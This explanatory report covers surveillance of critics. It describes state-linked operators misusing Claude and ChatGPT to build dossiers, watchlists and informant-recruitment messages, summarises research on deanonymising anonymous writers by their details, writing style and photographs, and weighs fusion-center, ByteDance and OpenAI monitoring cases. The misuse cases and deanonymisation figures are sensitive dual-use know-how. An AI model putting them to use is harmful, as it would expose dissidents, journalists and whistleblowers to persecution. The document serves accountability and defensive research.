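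The operator of the religious affairs desk had Claude compile dossiers on Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhists, Falun Gong members and Taiwanese Presbyterians, including some private citizens. The template had fields for each person's activities related to China, any scandals, and a "grab handle", meaning something officials could use to pressure them. The last field is good evidence of the dossiers' purpose, because an ordinary researcher would not need it.

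Anthropic linked three more accounts to Chinese police and state security. A city's cyber police unit used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to search a government surveillance database and send daily reports to supervisors. The accounts the unit tracked included that of Li Ying, an exile known as Teacher Li who publishes protest footage and censored news from China.

After Claude refused an earlier request, the police academy student used another account to produce the list of ten private citizens. The list sorted people by the action police should take, such as stopping them from petitioning the authorities, summoning them for a coercive talk, or closely monitoring their movements. Anthropic doesn't report that police acted on the list, which could have been an exercise. The list is still evidence that Claude would choose among named people and recommend what the police should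 do to them.

The third account belonged to a local state security bureau, which produced daily briefings on exiles and human rights groups. The bureau also asked Claude for the gathering point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver, and for the venues of Uyghur cultural events in Turkey. Organisers often publish such details, but it is worrying that a security bureau wanted them. The bureau's manual included a prompt telling Claude to act as an intelligence analyst serving the state. The manual is good evidence of routine use in that bureau, since an office has little reason to write instructions for a task it doesn't expect to repeat, but it doesn't show how many staff followed it.

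### Files on reporters

Journalists were targets in at least two of Anthropic's cases. In one, an operator working in Chinese monitored journalists in the Uyghur diaspora, particularly those at the Uyghur Post. The operator used Claude to plan a campaign to discredit them as a foreign front, file mass complaints about them to platforms and use bot networks against them. Anthropic doesn't report that anyone carried out the campaign, and it has only low confidence that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security.

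The same operator went further in Syria. Separate software collected messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups, and Claude used them to profile people who might be open to pressure, including some with relatives in Xinjiang, the Uyghurs' home region in China. Claude then wrote messages in Syrian Arabic to possible informants and translated their replies. Anthropic presents this as a live operation by someone who didn't speak Arabic, which makes it more likely that the plan against the journalists was serious.

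The other case is in the chapter on influence operations, so a reader looking only at surveillance would miss it. An operator whom Anthropic links with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates built personal files on prominent journalists and 18 members of the European Parliament. Anthropic couldn't confirm that the files reached their intended recipients.

### OpenAI's cases

The users in OpenAI's cases mostly wanted help describing or planning surveillance. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2025) covers a group that OpenAI named "Peer Review", whose members were probably in China. They used ChatGPT to write sales texts for a tool meant to find online calls to join human rights protests and report them to the Chinese authorities, and to fix the tool's code. The code mostly referred to Llama, an open-weight model from Meta, as the model doing the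 analysis. OpenAI therefore couldn't see what the tool collected or whether anyone had deployed it.

The group used ChatGPT for some of the work analysts do, such as translating screenshots that included announcements of Uyghur rights protests in Western cities. The volume of requests suggested that people were typing them by hand rather than sending them through an automated system.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) also describes a user who asked ChatGPT for project plans and promotional material for a social media "probe", and another who asked for a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records to warn of travel by "high-risk" people connected with Uyghurs. Neither user asked ChatGPT to do the monitoring. Other requests were closer to ordinary detective work. Users asked who funded an X account critical of the Chinese government and who had organised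 a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT gave them only public information, which didn't include the answers.

The most thoroughly checked OpenAI case is in the company's report *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). A user linked to Chinese law enforcement had ChatGPT edit status reports on "cyber special operations", a programme to silence critics at home and abroad. One status report described a fake obituary and gravestone photographs for the dissident Jie Lijian. OpenAI found an X account that had posted an obituary for him in August 2023. That month, Voice of America's Chinese service noted that a false rumour of his death was spreading.

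The user also referred to using AI for monitoring and profiling, and claimed that teams in one province had experimented with DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese open-weight models. OpenAI couldn't confirm the claim about the models. The outside evidence is therefore much stronger for the harassment than for AI surveillance.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes users who asked for the concept of a system that would automatically collect "harmful" posts by "key persons" and send warnings. They received about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data. Another group in the report asked for public information about Teacher Li and for insults to post at his team. The police-linked user had also described harassing him. Two companies have thus found several sets of users targeting him, which is stronger evidence of a sustained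 effort against him than any single account could provide.

### Why the two sets of cases differ

In Anthropic's cases, the model wrote working tools, sorted data about real people and produced reports day after day, while in OpenAI's it mostly wrote about surveillance that other people or other models were supposed to carry out. The evidence only partly supports the conclusion that language models learned to do analysts' work between 2025 and 2026.

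Better models probably explain much of the work of building surveillance systems. One person can't build a national interception platform with a chatbot that only writes short pieces of code, and models became much better at long programming tasks over this period. But the cases didn't require Anthropic's best models. Sabin points out that the surveillance operators used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus rather than the newer Fable or Mythos.

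Reading and sorting posts takes less skill. "Peer Review" had chosen a small version of Llama for that job by February 2025, so bulk reading may be missing from OpenAI's early cases only because operators used other companies' models for it. The comparison is also less direct than it looks, because the June 2026 request for a monitoring concept came from a group that seems to have been active mainly in late 2025, before Anthropic disrupted any of the operations in its chapter.

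The users in the two companies' cases also differed. OpenAI said its October 2025 cases involved individuals using ChatGPT rather than institutions adopting it, and called them a "limited snapshot". Anthropic's cases include an office with a manual and two units sharing a case-management system. Both companies may be seeing the less careful operators, since an agency that values secrecy has good reason not to send its watchlist to an American company. Klein told Axios that some operators had moved to open models when Anthropic's restrictions became too much trouble, and Anthropic cannot see their later work.

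The record also depends on what each company looked for. Anthropic gave surveillance its own chapter, while OpenAI put the police-linked user under covert influence operations. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, is also about two influence operations. An investigator following propaganda will mostly find posts, plans and progress reports, whereas one searching for surveillance is more likely to find code and dossiers.

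Neither company has published how many accounts it examined or how many surveillance cases it left out, so nobody can say how much each of these explanations contributes. Most plausibly, better programming ability made projects like the Malian one possible, while some bulk reading had already moved to models whose use no company could observe. Regular counts of accounts banned for surveillance, using a consistent definition, would be a better test of whether the practice is growing than another selection of striking cases.

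## Judging how well an anonymous account hides its author

A language model that sorts posts by political leaning can also look for clues to who wrote them. Whistleblowers, and activists under repressive governments, often rely on anonymous accounts. Suppose the official who leaks documents to Ruth Dekker also runs one, criticising the data centre. The platform may hold a phone number that the security service can demand. Even without it, she may give herself away through personal details scattered across many posts, her writing style, or the places in her photographs.

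Researchers have tested all three, using models on people whose identities they already knew or could check. None of these experiments shows a government unmasking a critic from her writing, though Iranian units have built software to identify the people behind messenger accounts.

### Precision and recall

Suppose the service has 100 anonymous accounts, all run by people in its files. A model names someone for 60 of them, 54 correctly, and gives no answer for the rest. Precision is the share of answers that are right, here 54 of 60, or 90%. Recall is the share of findable people the model found, here 54 of 100, or 54%. A model that answers only when its confidence is very high will have higher precision and lower recall. High recall exposes more of the people behind the accounts, and low precision puts others at risk because the service may question anyone the model wrongly names.

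### Details scattered over many posts

An anonymous account might mention a town in one post, a profession in another and a conference in a third. Each detail fits thousands of people, but perhaps only one person fits all three. Staab and colleagues showed in 2023 that language models could infer a writer's location, occupation and income from such remarks. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) then tested whether models could use them to identify the writer by name, in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*.

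Researchers began with 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave a summary of each person to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, at a cost of $1 to $4 per person. The researchers estimate that a human investigator could need hours for the same work.

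The other tests used fixed pools of candidates. In one, a program tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to their owners' accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. In two more, the researchers split each Reddit user's history in two and tried to match the halves.

| Test by Lermen and colleagues | People sought | Pool | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, Hacker News users | 338 | Open web | 67% | 90% |
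| Agent, scientists in redacted interviews | 33 | Open web | 27% | 82%, judged by hand |
| LinkedIn to Hacker News | 987 | 89,000 | 54% | 90% |
| Reddit histories split by date | About 5,000 | About 10,000 | About a third | 99% |
| Reddit histories split by film forum | 9,781 | 9,781 | 8.5% | 90% |

An older statistical method found only 0.1% of the people in the LinkedIn test. At 99% precision, the language models' recall is 45% in the paper's main results but 33% for the same pool in its analysis of pool size. The lower figure is safer to quote.

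A model may identify someone without being asked to. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) found that agents sometimes linked records to real people while doing a harmless task.

### Why a pool of thousands is not a pool of millions

A larger pool of candidates contains more people who resemble the author. Suppose one stranger in 100,000 fits the clues as well as she does. A pool of 1,000 will almost never contain such a person, but a pool of a million will contain about ten, and the model has no good way to choose between them and her. In the LinkedIn test, recall at 90% precision fell from 68% with 1,000 candidates to 55% with 89,000. Lermen and colleagues extrapolate that trend to about 45% for a million candidates and 27% for 100 million, but they didn't test pools that large.

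The author may also be missing from the pool of candidates. Everyone in the main tests was in the pool, but a government searching its files for an anonymous critic may have no file on her, and then any name it finds will be wrong. Lermen and colleagues estimate that if only one account in 10,000 had a match, a version of their method would still find 9% of those matches, and 90% of the identifications it made would be correct.

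That estimate is much less reliable than it looks. In a search of a million such accounts, 100 would have a match and the program would find nine of them. To keep precision at 90%, it could give only one wrong name. The researchers tested it on about 5,000 unmatched accounts, far too few to establish such a low error rate. If the program wrongly named one in every 5,000 unmatched accounts, it would produce nine right names and about 200 wrong ones.

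For Dekker's source, by contrast, results from large pools understate the risk. If 40 people in the ministry had access to the leaked documents, the service has only 40 candidates and probably has their office emails too.

### Whether the test accounts belonged to careful people

The Hacker News users had published their real names, so they had little reason to watch what else they gave away. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their recall, the share of users the program correctly identified, may therefore be too high. They argue that wrong guesses should be no more common among careful people, so any name the program gives is still likely to be right.

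The second half of that argument doesn't follow. If the people behind the 100 accounts are careful enough to cut the right answers from 54 to 6, but the six wrong answers remain, precision falls from 90% to 50%.

In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) generated 822 synthetic interviews from facts about real people who had introduced themselves publicly on Reddit. The best models, searching the web, named about 48% of them. Among 1,250 real anonymised interviews with professionals, the researchers could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4%. They used a different model on the real interviews and could not tell how many matches they had missed, so the true gap may be smaller. Even so, people who haven't introduced themselves publicly seem much harder to identify.

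### Writing style

Punctuation, sentence length and favourite phrases can identify a writer who reveals nothing about her life. Researchers used to need samples of each suspect's writing. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text, without comparison samples, web access or a list of names.

Their largest test used 15,136 reviews that had never been public, written about papers submitted to a machine learning conference in 2020. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of them. On a sample of 2,000, giving it a list of 3,672 possible names raised the figure to 76%, which again shows the danger of a short list. The model also gave the right username for 31% of recent Reddit comments. A username could connect an unsigned text to an account full of personal details, even though it isn't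 a real name.

The results depend heavily on how much of a person's writing was in the model's training data. Fable 5.2 identified 69% of comments by people who had posted more than 500 times in a forum over the previous year, but only 2% of comments by people who had been inactive there. It named none of the reviewers it had rated as completely unfamiliar. An official who has never published anything is therefore fairly safe from this method, though someone with access to her emails could still identify her by comparing them with the account's posts.

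A reporter is much more exposed than someone who has published little. In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper describes how Claude Opus 4.7 named her from 125 words of an unpublished draft. It could not name friends who had published little, and it attributed some of their messages to other members of their circle. If a ministry used a model to look for a source, that kind of mistake could put the source's colleague under suspicion. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that another writer replicated the result with a passage from his 2019 book, but this adds little evidence because the book may have been in the model's training data.

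Answers also vary from one attempt to the next, as users complain in the forum thread *Claude doesn't know who you are*. When Desai and colleagues ran their Reddit test five times, overall accuracy barely changed, but only a third of the comments received the same name every time. The model's stated confidence is a better guide to which answers are right. On the public texts, 87% of Fable 5.2's answers with a stated confidence of at least 25% were correct, so a searcher could discard the less confident answers and keep most of the correct ones.

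These tests don't isolate style, because a text's subject also points to its author. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly suggested an author for 12% of 34 research papers when given five keywords about each, 53% when given the title and abstract, and 76% when given the full text. *De-Anonymization at Scale via Tournament-Style Attribution* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) reports matching anonymous reviews by the same author in pools of tens of thousands with accuracy "well above chance", but even 1% accuracy would fit that description in a pool that size.

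A match in style shouldn't count as proof of authorship, since models can also forge style. Desai and colleagues had Opus 5.5 imitate Reddit users, giving it only each person's username and the name of a Reddit forum. The model then attributed at least one of its imitations to the real user for 74 of the 166 accounts it could already recognise. Someone could use the same ability to frame an official.

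### Places in photographs

A photograph file may contain the coordinates where it was taken, which are easy to remove. The picture can still show clues to the location, such as a type of kerb, a species of tree or part of a shop sign. *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) mentions an early test of OpenAI's o3 model that used 50 personal selfies.

*Not Where You Think* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested geolocation on 525 ordinary outdoor photographs from around the world, excluding famous landmarks and anything that directly stated the location. Gemini 3 Flash placed 26% of them within a kilometre of the correct location and 58% within 25 kilometres, at about 17 cents per photograph. These percentages are equivalent to recall, with the whole world as the pool. The paper doesn't report precision for a model that answers only when its confidence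 is high.

Many of the photographs came from public collections that the model could have seen in training, which may have inflated the result. But Google has since released stronger models. A kilometre is also close enough to matter when the service already has a list of suspects, because only one of them may live in that neighbourhood.

### What has been measured about defences

**Separate accounts.** A new username does little to hide an author who keeps writing about the same life. In the Reddit test split by date, the researchers discarded a full year of comments between the two halves of each account and still rejoined about a third of the accounts at 99% precision. In the test split by film forum, they rejoined only 2.8% at the same precision. The program in the second test had only opinions about films to work with, so the comparison suggests that keeping subjects apart helps but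 doesn't show how much. Neither test included people who were trying to keep two accounts apart.

An anonymous account is harder to identify when it reveals fewer details. The clearest measurement comes from the film test, in which the program, at 90% precision, found 3% of users who had mentioned one film in both halves, 23% of those with five to nine films in common, and 48% of those with ten or more. Lermen, in *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs*, suggests that users ask whether a team of clever investigators could identify them from their posts. This is a sensible question if users consider all their posts together. Deleting old posts may keep them out of future searches, but it doesn't remove them from models already trained on them.

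**Rewriting and editing.** A model can rewrite a text to disguise its style, and researchers have compared identification before and after.

| Change | Tested on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking names | 143 synthetic interviews (Wen and Li) | 75% | 62% |
| Masking names and paraphrasing | Same interviews | 75% | 46% |
| Replacing true details with false ones | Same interviews | 75% | 34% |
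| Paraphrasing | Reddit comments, Opus 5.5 (Desai and colleagues) | 17% | 10% |
| Paraphrasing | Unpublished peer reviews (Desai and colleagues) | About 41% | About 15% |
| Editing small visual clues | Photographs placed within 1 km (Shi and colleagues) | 26% | 4% |

The interview figures are averages over 12 model set-ups, and Wen and Li chose only interviews in which at least one set-up had already identified the speaker. An average can also hide the danger to one person. After the researchers masked the names, at least one set-up still identified the speaker in 85% of the interviews.

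Rewriting works best against a program that looks mainly at style. Khan, He and colleagues (2026), in *I Am No One*, had a small open-weight model describe each author's writing habits and then remove them from the text. On reviews by nine authors, the identifying program's F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale of 0 to 100, fell from 77 to 21. It rose back to 35 when the researchers retrained the program on rewritten text, as a determined opponent would.

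*Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) tested a program that linked anonymous chatbot conversations to the same users' earlier ones. When the program compared what people wrote about, rewriting the text did almost nothing to prevent this. It correctly linked at least one conversation for 50% to 75% of about 30 programmers, but for at most about 10% of 500 to 1,500 general users. At the same setting, it also wrongly linked up to 10% of people who had no earlier conversations on file, so a search among thousands of strangers would produce hundreds of false leads.

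False details and edited photographs gave the largest reductions in their respective tests, but they are poor choices for a whistleblower because an invented job or an altered street can discredit her evidence. She would usually do better to leave out the detail or the photograph.

An editor who checks a source's draft by asking a commercial chatbot who wrote it gives the text to another company, and Pham and colleagues' results suggest that removing the account details may not hide who sent it. A model running on the newsroom's own computer avoids this risk. If that model identifies the source, the draft needs more work, but if it fails, a stronger model or an investigator with a list of 40 officials may still succeed.

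## Deciding when monitoring of technology's critics is justified

If someone who criticises a data centre from an anonymous account also writes that it should burn, police have a good reason to find out who runs the account, but not to identify everyone who signed a petition against the building, even if the petitioners use the same slogans.

### Five questions

1. Is there a specific threat? This means an identifiable crime, such as setting fire to a particular building. A prediction that opposition might turn violent doesn't count, because it fits almost any heated dispute.
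2. Is the person under surveillance connected to the threat? Making it or offering to help is a connection, but sharing the opinion behind it is not.
3. Does the record go beyond the threat? A file on an arson threat has no need for a list of who spoke at a planning meeting.
4. Who receives the record? An officer guarding the building may need it, while a ministry that wants the building finished usually doesn't.
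5. When will the agency delete it? Without an end date, a file can follow a man for years after police have decided he was joking.

Suppose a man comments under one of Ruth Dekker's articles that he will be at the data centre site on Friday with petrol. Officers identify him, check whether he has threatened anyone before and knock on his door. If he turns out to be harmless, they record that and delete the file after a fixed period. This is justified unless they also copy the names of the 40 people who liked his comment, or send the file to the ministry, which could search it for Dekker's source.

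The legal requirement of proportionality applies here too, so reading a public comment needs little justification and infecting a phone needs a great deal.

Police who wait for a specific threat will miss some attackers, because attackers don't always announce themselves. But police can respond to a general danger without collecting anything about critics, for example by guarding a site or advising councillors on securing their homes. Patrols can also protect equipment regardless of who is vandalising it. One intelligence briefing about vandalised licence plate cameras included an instruction to officers to "increase patrols around ALPR", meaning the cameras, according to 404 Media's *The Government is Monitoring Anti-Flock TikTok and Instagram Accounts*.

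### Real attacks and rare threats

Violence against data centres and their supporters is a real danger. Someone fired 13 shots through the door of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who supported a local data centre, and left a note reading "No data centers". Police had arrested nobody when Klippenstein's *New Intel Bureau Eyes AI Data Center Critics* described the case in 2026. In 2021 the authorities arrested Seth Pendley and charged him with trying to blow up a data centre in Virginia, and he is now in prison.

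*A Year of Monitoring* (2026), by the Soufan Center, a security research group, adds more recent cases. In May a township treasurer in Michigan resigned, citing death threats, while a disputed data centre was being built. In June the authorities disrupted a plot to kill senior officials at a White House event, and the plotters' many grievances included data centres' use of water.

The Soufan Center also collected posts about data centres, mainly from X and Reddit, between July 2025 and July 2026. It found that explicit and credible threats "remain a fraction" of the content opposing data centres, though it gives no percentage. Hundreds of posts and comments contained threatening language, including harassment and obvious exaggeration. Most direct threats of violence were against buildings and equipment, and few were against people.

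This finding shows that opposition by itself is a poor sign of danger. A Gallup poll found that seven in ten Americans oppose having an AI data centre built locally. Even if every future attacker shared that view, learning that someone holds it would multiply the probability that they are an attacker by only about 1.4 (1 ÷ 0.7), for example from one in a million to 1.4 in a million. A threat against a named building is far rarer than opposition, so it can be much stronger evidence of danger. The finding doesn't justify ignoring such threats, since one gunman can do serious harm, and a study of public posts will miss plans that people make in private.

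### What US agencies wrote about critics

Most of the documents that came to light in spring and summer 2026 passed through fusion centers, US offices where local, state and federal police share intelligence. The Brennan Center, a legal research institute, says these offices have long monitored lawful protest and produced flawed analysis. Daniel Boguslaw, a freelance journalist, obtained or first reported much of the new material, so the stories aren't fully independent discoveries. But the documents come from many agencies and are strong evidence of what those agencies told each other, though weaker evidence of what officers did next.

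| Documents | Specific danger described | What they add to it | Who received them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia bulletin, December 2025 | No known plan, but online talk of sabotage | Boycotts, protests and complaints about bills | The national fusion center network |
| Capitol Police note, April 2026 | The Indianapolis shooting, but no threat to Congress under investigation | Ordinary reasons for opposing data centres | Police organisations and fusion centers nationwide |
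| Reports obtained by WIRED | Murders linked to one group, and online calls for attacks | Town halls, photography and a critical video | Police and intelligence agencies |
| Briefings on Flock cameras, 2026 | Damaged cameras and videos of the damage | Cities planning lawful events | Fusion centers in several states, and in one case a national working group |

None of the reporting gives a deletion date for any of these records, so the fifth question remains unanswered. AI was mainly the subject of the criticism in these cases, and the reporting doesn't show that any agency used it to find the posts. Officers could have found them with monitoring products or with an ordinary search.

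A bulletin from the Delaware Valley Intelligence Center, a fusion center inside Philadelphia's police department, says that "domestic violent extremists" are "likely interested in targeting" AI data centres, but acknowledges "a lack of specific information on plans". It also treats lawful protest as a warning sign. The signs of a growing threat quoted in The Intercept's *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI* include "more disruptive First Amendment activity", calls for boycotts and "extensive criticism of higher utility bills".

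The part of the bulletin about comments on a local Facebook post could pass the test. Commenters had discussed a proposed Amazon data centre near Berwick, Pennsylvania, as a possible target, so police could reasonably have looked into the comments and told officers near the site about them. The list of signs fails because complaining about an electricity bill doesn't connect anyone with a plan to burn a building.

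The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philly police said anti-AI posts on social media suggest data centers could* reports that the bulletin cites news articles, a journal article and Department of Homeland Security reports, so local analysts may have found some posts themselves and copied others from federal reports. This makes the bulletin less clear evidence of police searching social media than the headline suggests. The user who wanted to "burn down" data centres is unnamed, which limits the harm to that person. The police said such assessments don't "characterize lawful activity or constitutionally protected speech as criminal conduct", but a spokesman declined to say whether the monitoring continued.

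The intelligence bureau of the Capitol Police, the force that protects the US Congress, wrote the April note. The bureau said the force "is not investigating any data center-motivated threats to Members of Congress". It quoted a social media user who warned politicians that people would "express ourselves via violence over words", but said the comment wasn't an actionable threat.

Klippenstein calls this spying on public opposition, which seems too harsh for much of the note. An unknown gunman had just shot at a politician's home over a data centre, and a force that protects politicians had good reason to tell colleagues about it. Quoting a violent comment is also far narrower than watching everyone who opposes data centres. The note is weaker where it lists environmental damage, rising energy costs and job losses as reasons for the opposition, since these might help an officer understand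 a threat but can't help identify who made it.

WIRED obtained over a thousand pages of internal reports by fusion centers, the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security. Gizmodo's *The Feds and Law Enforcement Are Worried AI Backlash Could Turn Into* quotes a New York police intelligence bureau's prediction that AI could lead to protests "that devolve into civil unrest and anti-tech violent extremist activity". The term "anti-tech violent extremist" doesn't appear in the public reports on extremism by the FBI or the Department of Homeland Security.

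The label covers very different people. The New York bureau discussed Ziz LaSota, the alleged leader of a group with extreme views about AI that investigators have linked to several murders. That is a proper subject for police intelligence. Several fusion centers kept track of town halls and budget meetings where residents complained about data centers. After the Indianapolis shooting, police might want to send an officer to such a meeting, but they need only its time and place to do that.

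A Northern Virginia center listed "photography" among suspicious activities, alongside attempted break-ins. An attacker might well photograph a site first, but so would Dekker or a resident preparing an objection. Taking a photograph could justify a brief question from a guard, but it shouldn't put someone in a national database unless something else connects them with a crime.

The photography example comes from *Feds Targeting “Anti-Tech Extremism” as AI Backlash Spreads*, a partisan article in The New American that quotes WIRED at length. The article also describes how SITE, a private intelligence firm with police customers, flagged a video about a Meta data centre's effects on its neighbours in Georgia. WIRED found that nothing in the video advocated violence. SITE's founder, Rita Katz, said that even "trolling remarks have an informative value" in communities linked to real harm. That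 is a fair defence of SITE's reading of a forum where users call for attacks on executives, but it doesn't justify flagging a critical news video.

Spencer Reynolds, a civil rights lawyer, objects that reports of suspicious activity often describe vague or innocent behaviour and let officers "inject their own biases", according to Tom's Hardware's *Leaks reveal US authorities concerned about the rise of ‘anti-tech extremists’*. The FBI told Gizmodo that it investigates people who commit or intend violence and federal crimes. If its agents followed that description, they would have no reason to keep files on people for speaking at town halls.

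### Opponents of licence plate cameras

The Flock briefings contain both the best and the worst reasons for monitoring. Flock Safety sells cameras that automatically read the number plates of passing cars, and police can search the records. Vandals have damaged or removed a few dozen of the cameras. A Colorado fusion center described an Instagram user who posted daily videos of himself disabling Flock cameras "until they're all gone". Monitoring his account is easy to justify because the videos are evidence of a crime.

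DeFlock is a public map of the cameras and a loose movement of residents who ask their councils to cancel contracts with Flock. A North Florida briefing from July lists 11 cities taking part in DeFlock's week of action, a series of public meetings, marches and information sessions. It also lists seven cases of damaged or missing cameras in Florida. Listing them together suggests that the events are connected with the damage. 404 Media concludes that the authorities are trying to link political opponents of surveillance with the people who destroy cameras.

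The Colorado briefing does give one link between the map and vandalism, saying that vandals have used the map to find cameras. That would justify patrols near mapped cameras, and perhaps an investigation of a user who had announced an attack. It doesn't justify monitoring everyone who uses the map, which also helps drivers and councillors see how many cameras a town has. DeFlock's creator, Will Freeman, says the project has never called for vandalism and that some accounts in the briefings used its name without permission. Police could settle part of that dispute by citing the post in which DeFlock supposedly encouraged damage.

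Another briefing describes how university police found a device in a driver's car that could locate Flock cameras. The driver was active in DeFlock and had published software that looks for weaknesses in internet-connected devices. Security researchers write such software too, so to justify monitoring him, officers would need evidence that he had broken into something or planned to.

The *Officer Safety Situational Awareness Bulletin* (2025) from Houston HIDTA, a federally funded anti-drug programme, warns about Have I Been Flocked, a critic's website that publishes police searches of Flock's system. The site's supporters obtained the search records through public records requests. The bulletin says suspects could discover they are under investigation and retaliate against officers or witnesses. This is a serious concern, and it could justify removing officers' names or delaying publication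 until a case is over.

The bulletin advises that the stated reason for a search should "be as vague as permissible (e.g., “Investigation”)". If officers follow this advice, nobody reading a log will be able to tell whether a search was for a burglar or a DeFlock organiser. The bulletin also suggests excluding agencies that release their search logs. Van Pelt reports in *FBI Circulates Bulletin*, an article on the website itself, that an FBI gang unit in Atlanta forwarded the bulletin to the bureau's wider intelligence community. The bulletin doesn't mention AI being used to monitor the site.

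### Proposals to watch critics more widely

Republican lawmakers have asked the FBI to investigate opposition to data centres as a Chinese influence campaign (Collins, 2026, *Republicans call on FBI to investigate anti-datacenter sentiment as a Chinese psyop*). The idea has some basis, since OpenAI found Chinese-linked accounts trying to influence American debates about AI. The FBI can investigate those accounts and whoever pays for them. But a resident's argument about her water supply doesn't connect her with a foreign government just because those accounts make the same argument.

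AI industry groups want the government to designate AI as critical infrastructure, a status that covers dams, nuclear plants and hospitals. *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* (Boguslaw, 2026) reports that this would let AI companies and federal police exchange more information about US citizens. Its unnamed sources say the main effect would be more surveillance of critics, but their prediction is hard to check. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues for the designation on the grounds that almost every other critical sector now depends on AI. A designation could address that dependence and still forbid police to send companies information about people who have only criticised them.

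The clearest sign that AI might be used for this monitoring comes from the FBI's Threat Screening Center, which runs the federal terrorism watchlist. Coin Center's *The FBI wants to use predictive AI for its watchlist* describes the center's interest in "predictive AI capabilities" but does not show that it uses them. The watchlist's rules require reasonable suspicion and forbid adding anyone solely for protected beliefs or activities. A program could still count these alongside other signs of a threat, so it matters what agencies treat as a sign. Software trained on the Philadelphia list could raise someone's score for complaining about a bill.

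### ByteDance and the reporters

Companies have their own reasons to watch critics, and they sometimes already hold the data to do so. In October 2022, Forbes reported that a team at ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, had planned to use the app to monitor the location of specific Americans. TikTok denied that it had ever targeted journalists.

Two months later ByteDance admitted that employees had obtained TikTok data on at least two reporters, Emily Baker-White, who wrote the Forbes story, and Cristina Criddle of the Financial Times, and on a small number of people connected with them. Criddle later told the BBC that the account they tracked was in her cat's name. The employees were trying to find out who was leaking company information. They used IP addresses to check whether the reporters had been near any ByteDance staff, but didn't find the source.

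Four employees lost their jobs. ByteDance said it had reorganised the audit department responsible and removed its access to US data. Forbes reported in March 2023 that the US Justice Department was investigating the tracking. Because ByteDance admitted to it, the case is much better documented than most claims of corporate surveillance.

ByteDance could legitimately have searched its own document logs to see which employees had opened the leaked files. The reporters were outsiders who had threatened nobody, and they had given TikTok their data to watch videos. Tracking them therefore fails the first two questions, even though the leaks were real. Comparing internet addresses doesn't require AI, and nothing ByteDance disclosed shows that its employees used any.

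### OpenAI's subpoenas

Unlike ByteDance's employees, who looked at data in secret, OpenAI openly subpoenaed its critics for documents in the lawsuit Elon Musk had filed to stop it from becoming a for-profit business. A subpoena is a legal demand for documents or testimony, and lawyers in a US civil case can usually issue one without asking a judge first.

At least seven nonprofits that had criticised OpenAI received subpoenas in 2025, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). The Verge's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* lists the San Francisco Foundation, Ekō, the Future of Life Institute and Encode among them. Encode, a small AI policy group, had supported SB 53, a California law requiring AI companies to disclose more about safety. It had also filed a brief backing some of Musk's arguments.

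In August 2025, a sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena to the home of Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner. Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*, reports that the subpoena asked for all his private communications about SB 53. Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog Midas Project, said he had in effect received a demand to list "every journalist, congressional office, partner organization, former employee" and member of the public his group had spoken to about OpenAI's restructuring.

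Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode's support for Musk and its incompletely disclosed funding raised "legitimate questions". He said OpenAI wanted to know whether competitors were working with the group. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* also reports him saying that having a sheriff deliver subpoenas is standard and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53. Calvin and Johnston denied receiving money from Musk, and Calvin accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate critics. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great".

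Encode refused to hand over anything. Calvin says OpenAI never answered Encode's objection and that a magistrate judge criticised OpenAI's wider conduct in gathering evidence (quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI #15*). On 29 August 2025, a magistrate judge temporarily blocked OpenAI from seeking more evidence about Musk's $97.4 billion offer to buy it and Meta's possible involvement (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*). As Koenig describes it, that ruling didn't decide whether Encode had to produce Calvin's messages. A jury has since thrown out Musk's lawsuit (PBS, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*), so a court may never rule on that question.

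None of the recipients has shown that OpenAI used AI to choose them or to examine their records. The actions they describe are ordinary legal work by a company that makes AI.

### Whether a demand for contacts is surveillance

The best argument that a subpoena isn't surveillance is that the recipient knows about it and can refuse. Stelios Kouloglou, whose phone was infected while he was investigating Pegasus, had no such chance. A judge can also narrow or cancel a subpoena and restrict who sees the documents. Courts need access to some evidence even when people would rather keep it private. If Musk had secretly paid a group to file a brief, OpenAI would have had a fair reason to find out. On this view, an unreasonable subpoena is an abuse of legal procedure, and calling it surveillance blurs the difference between asking for a document and stealing it.

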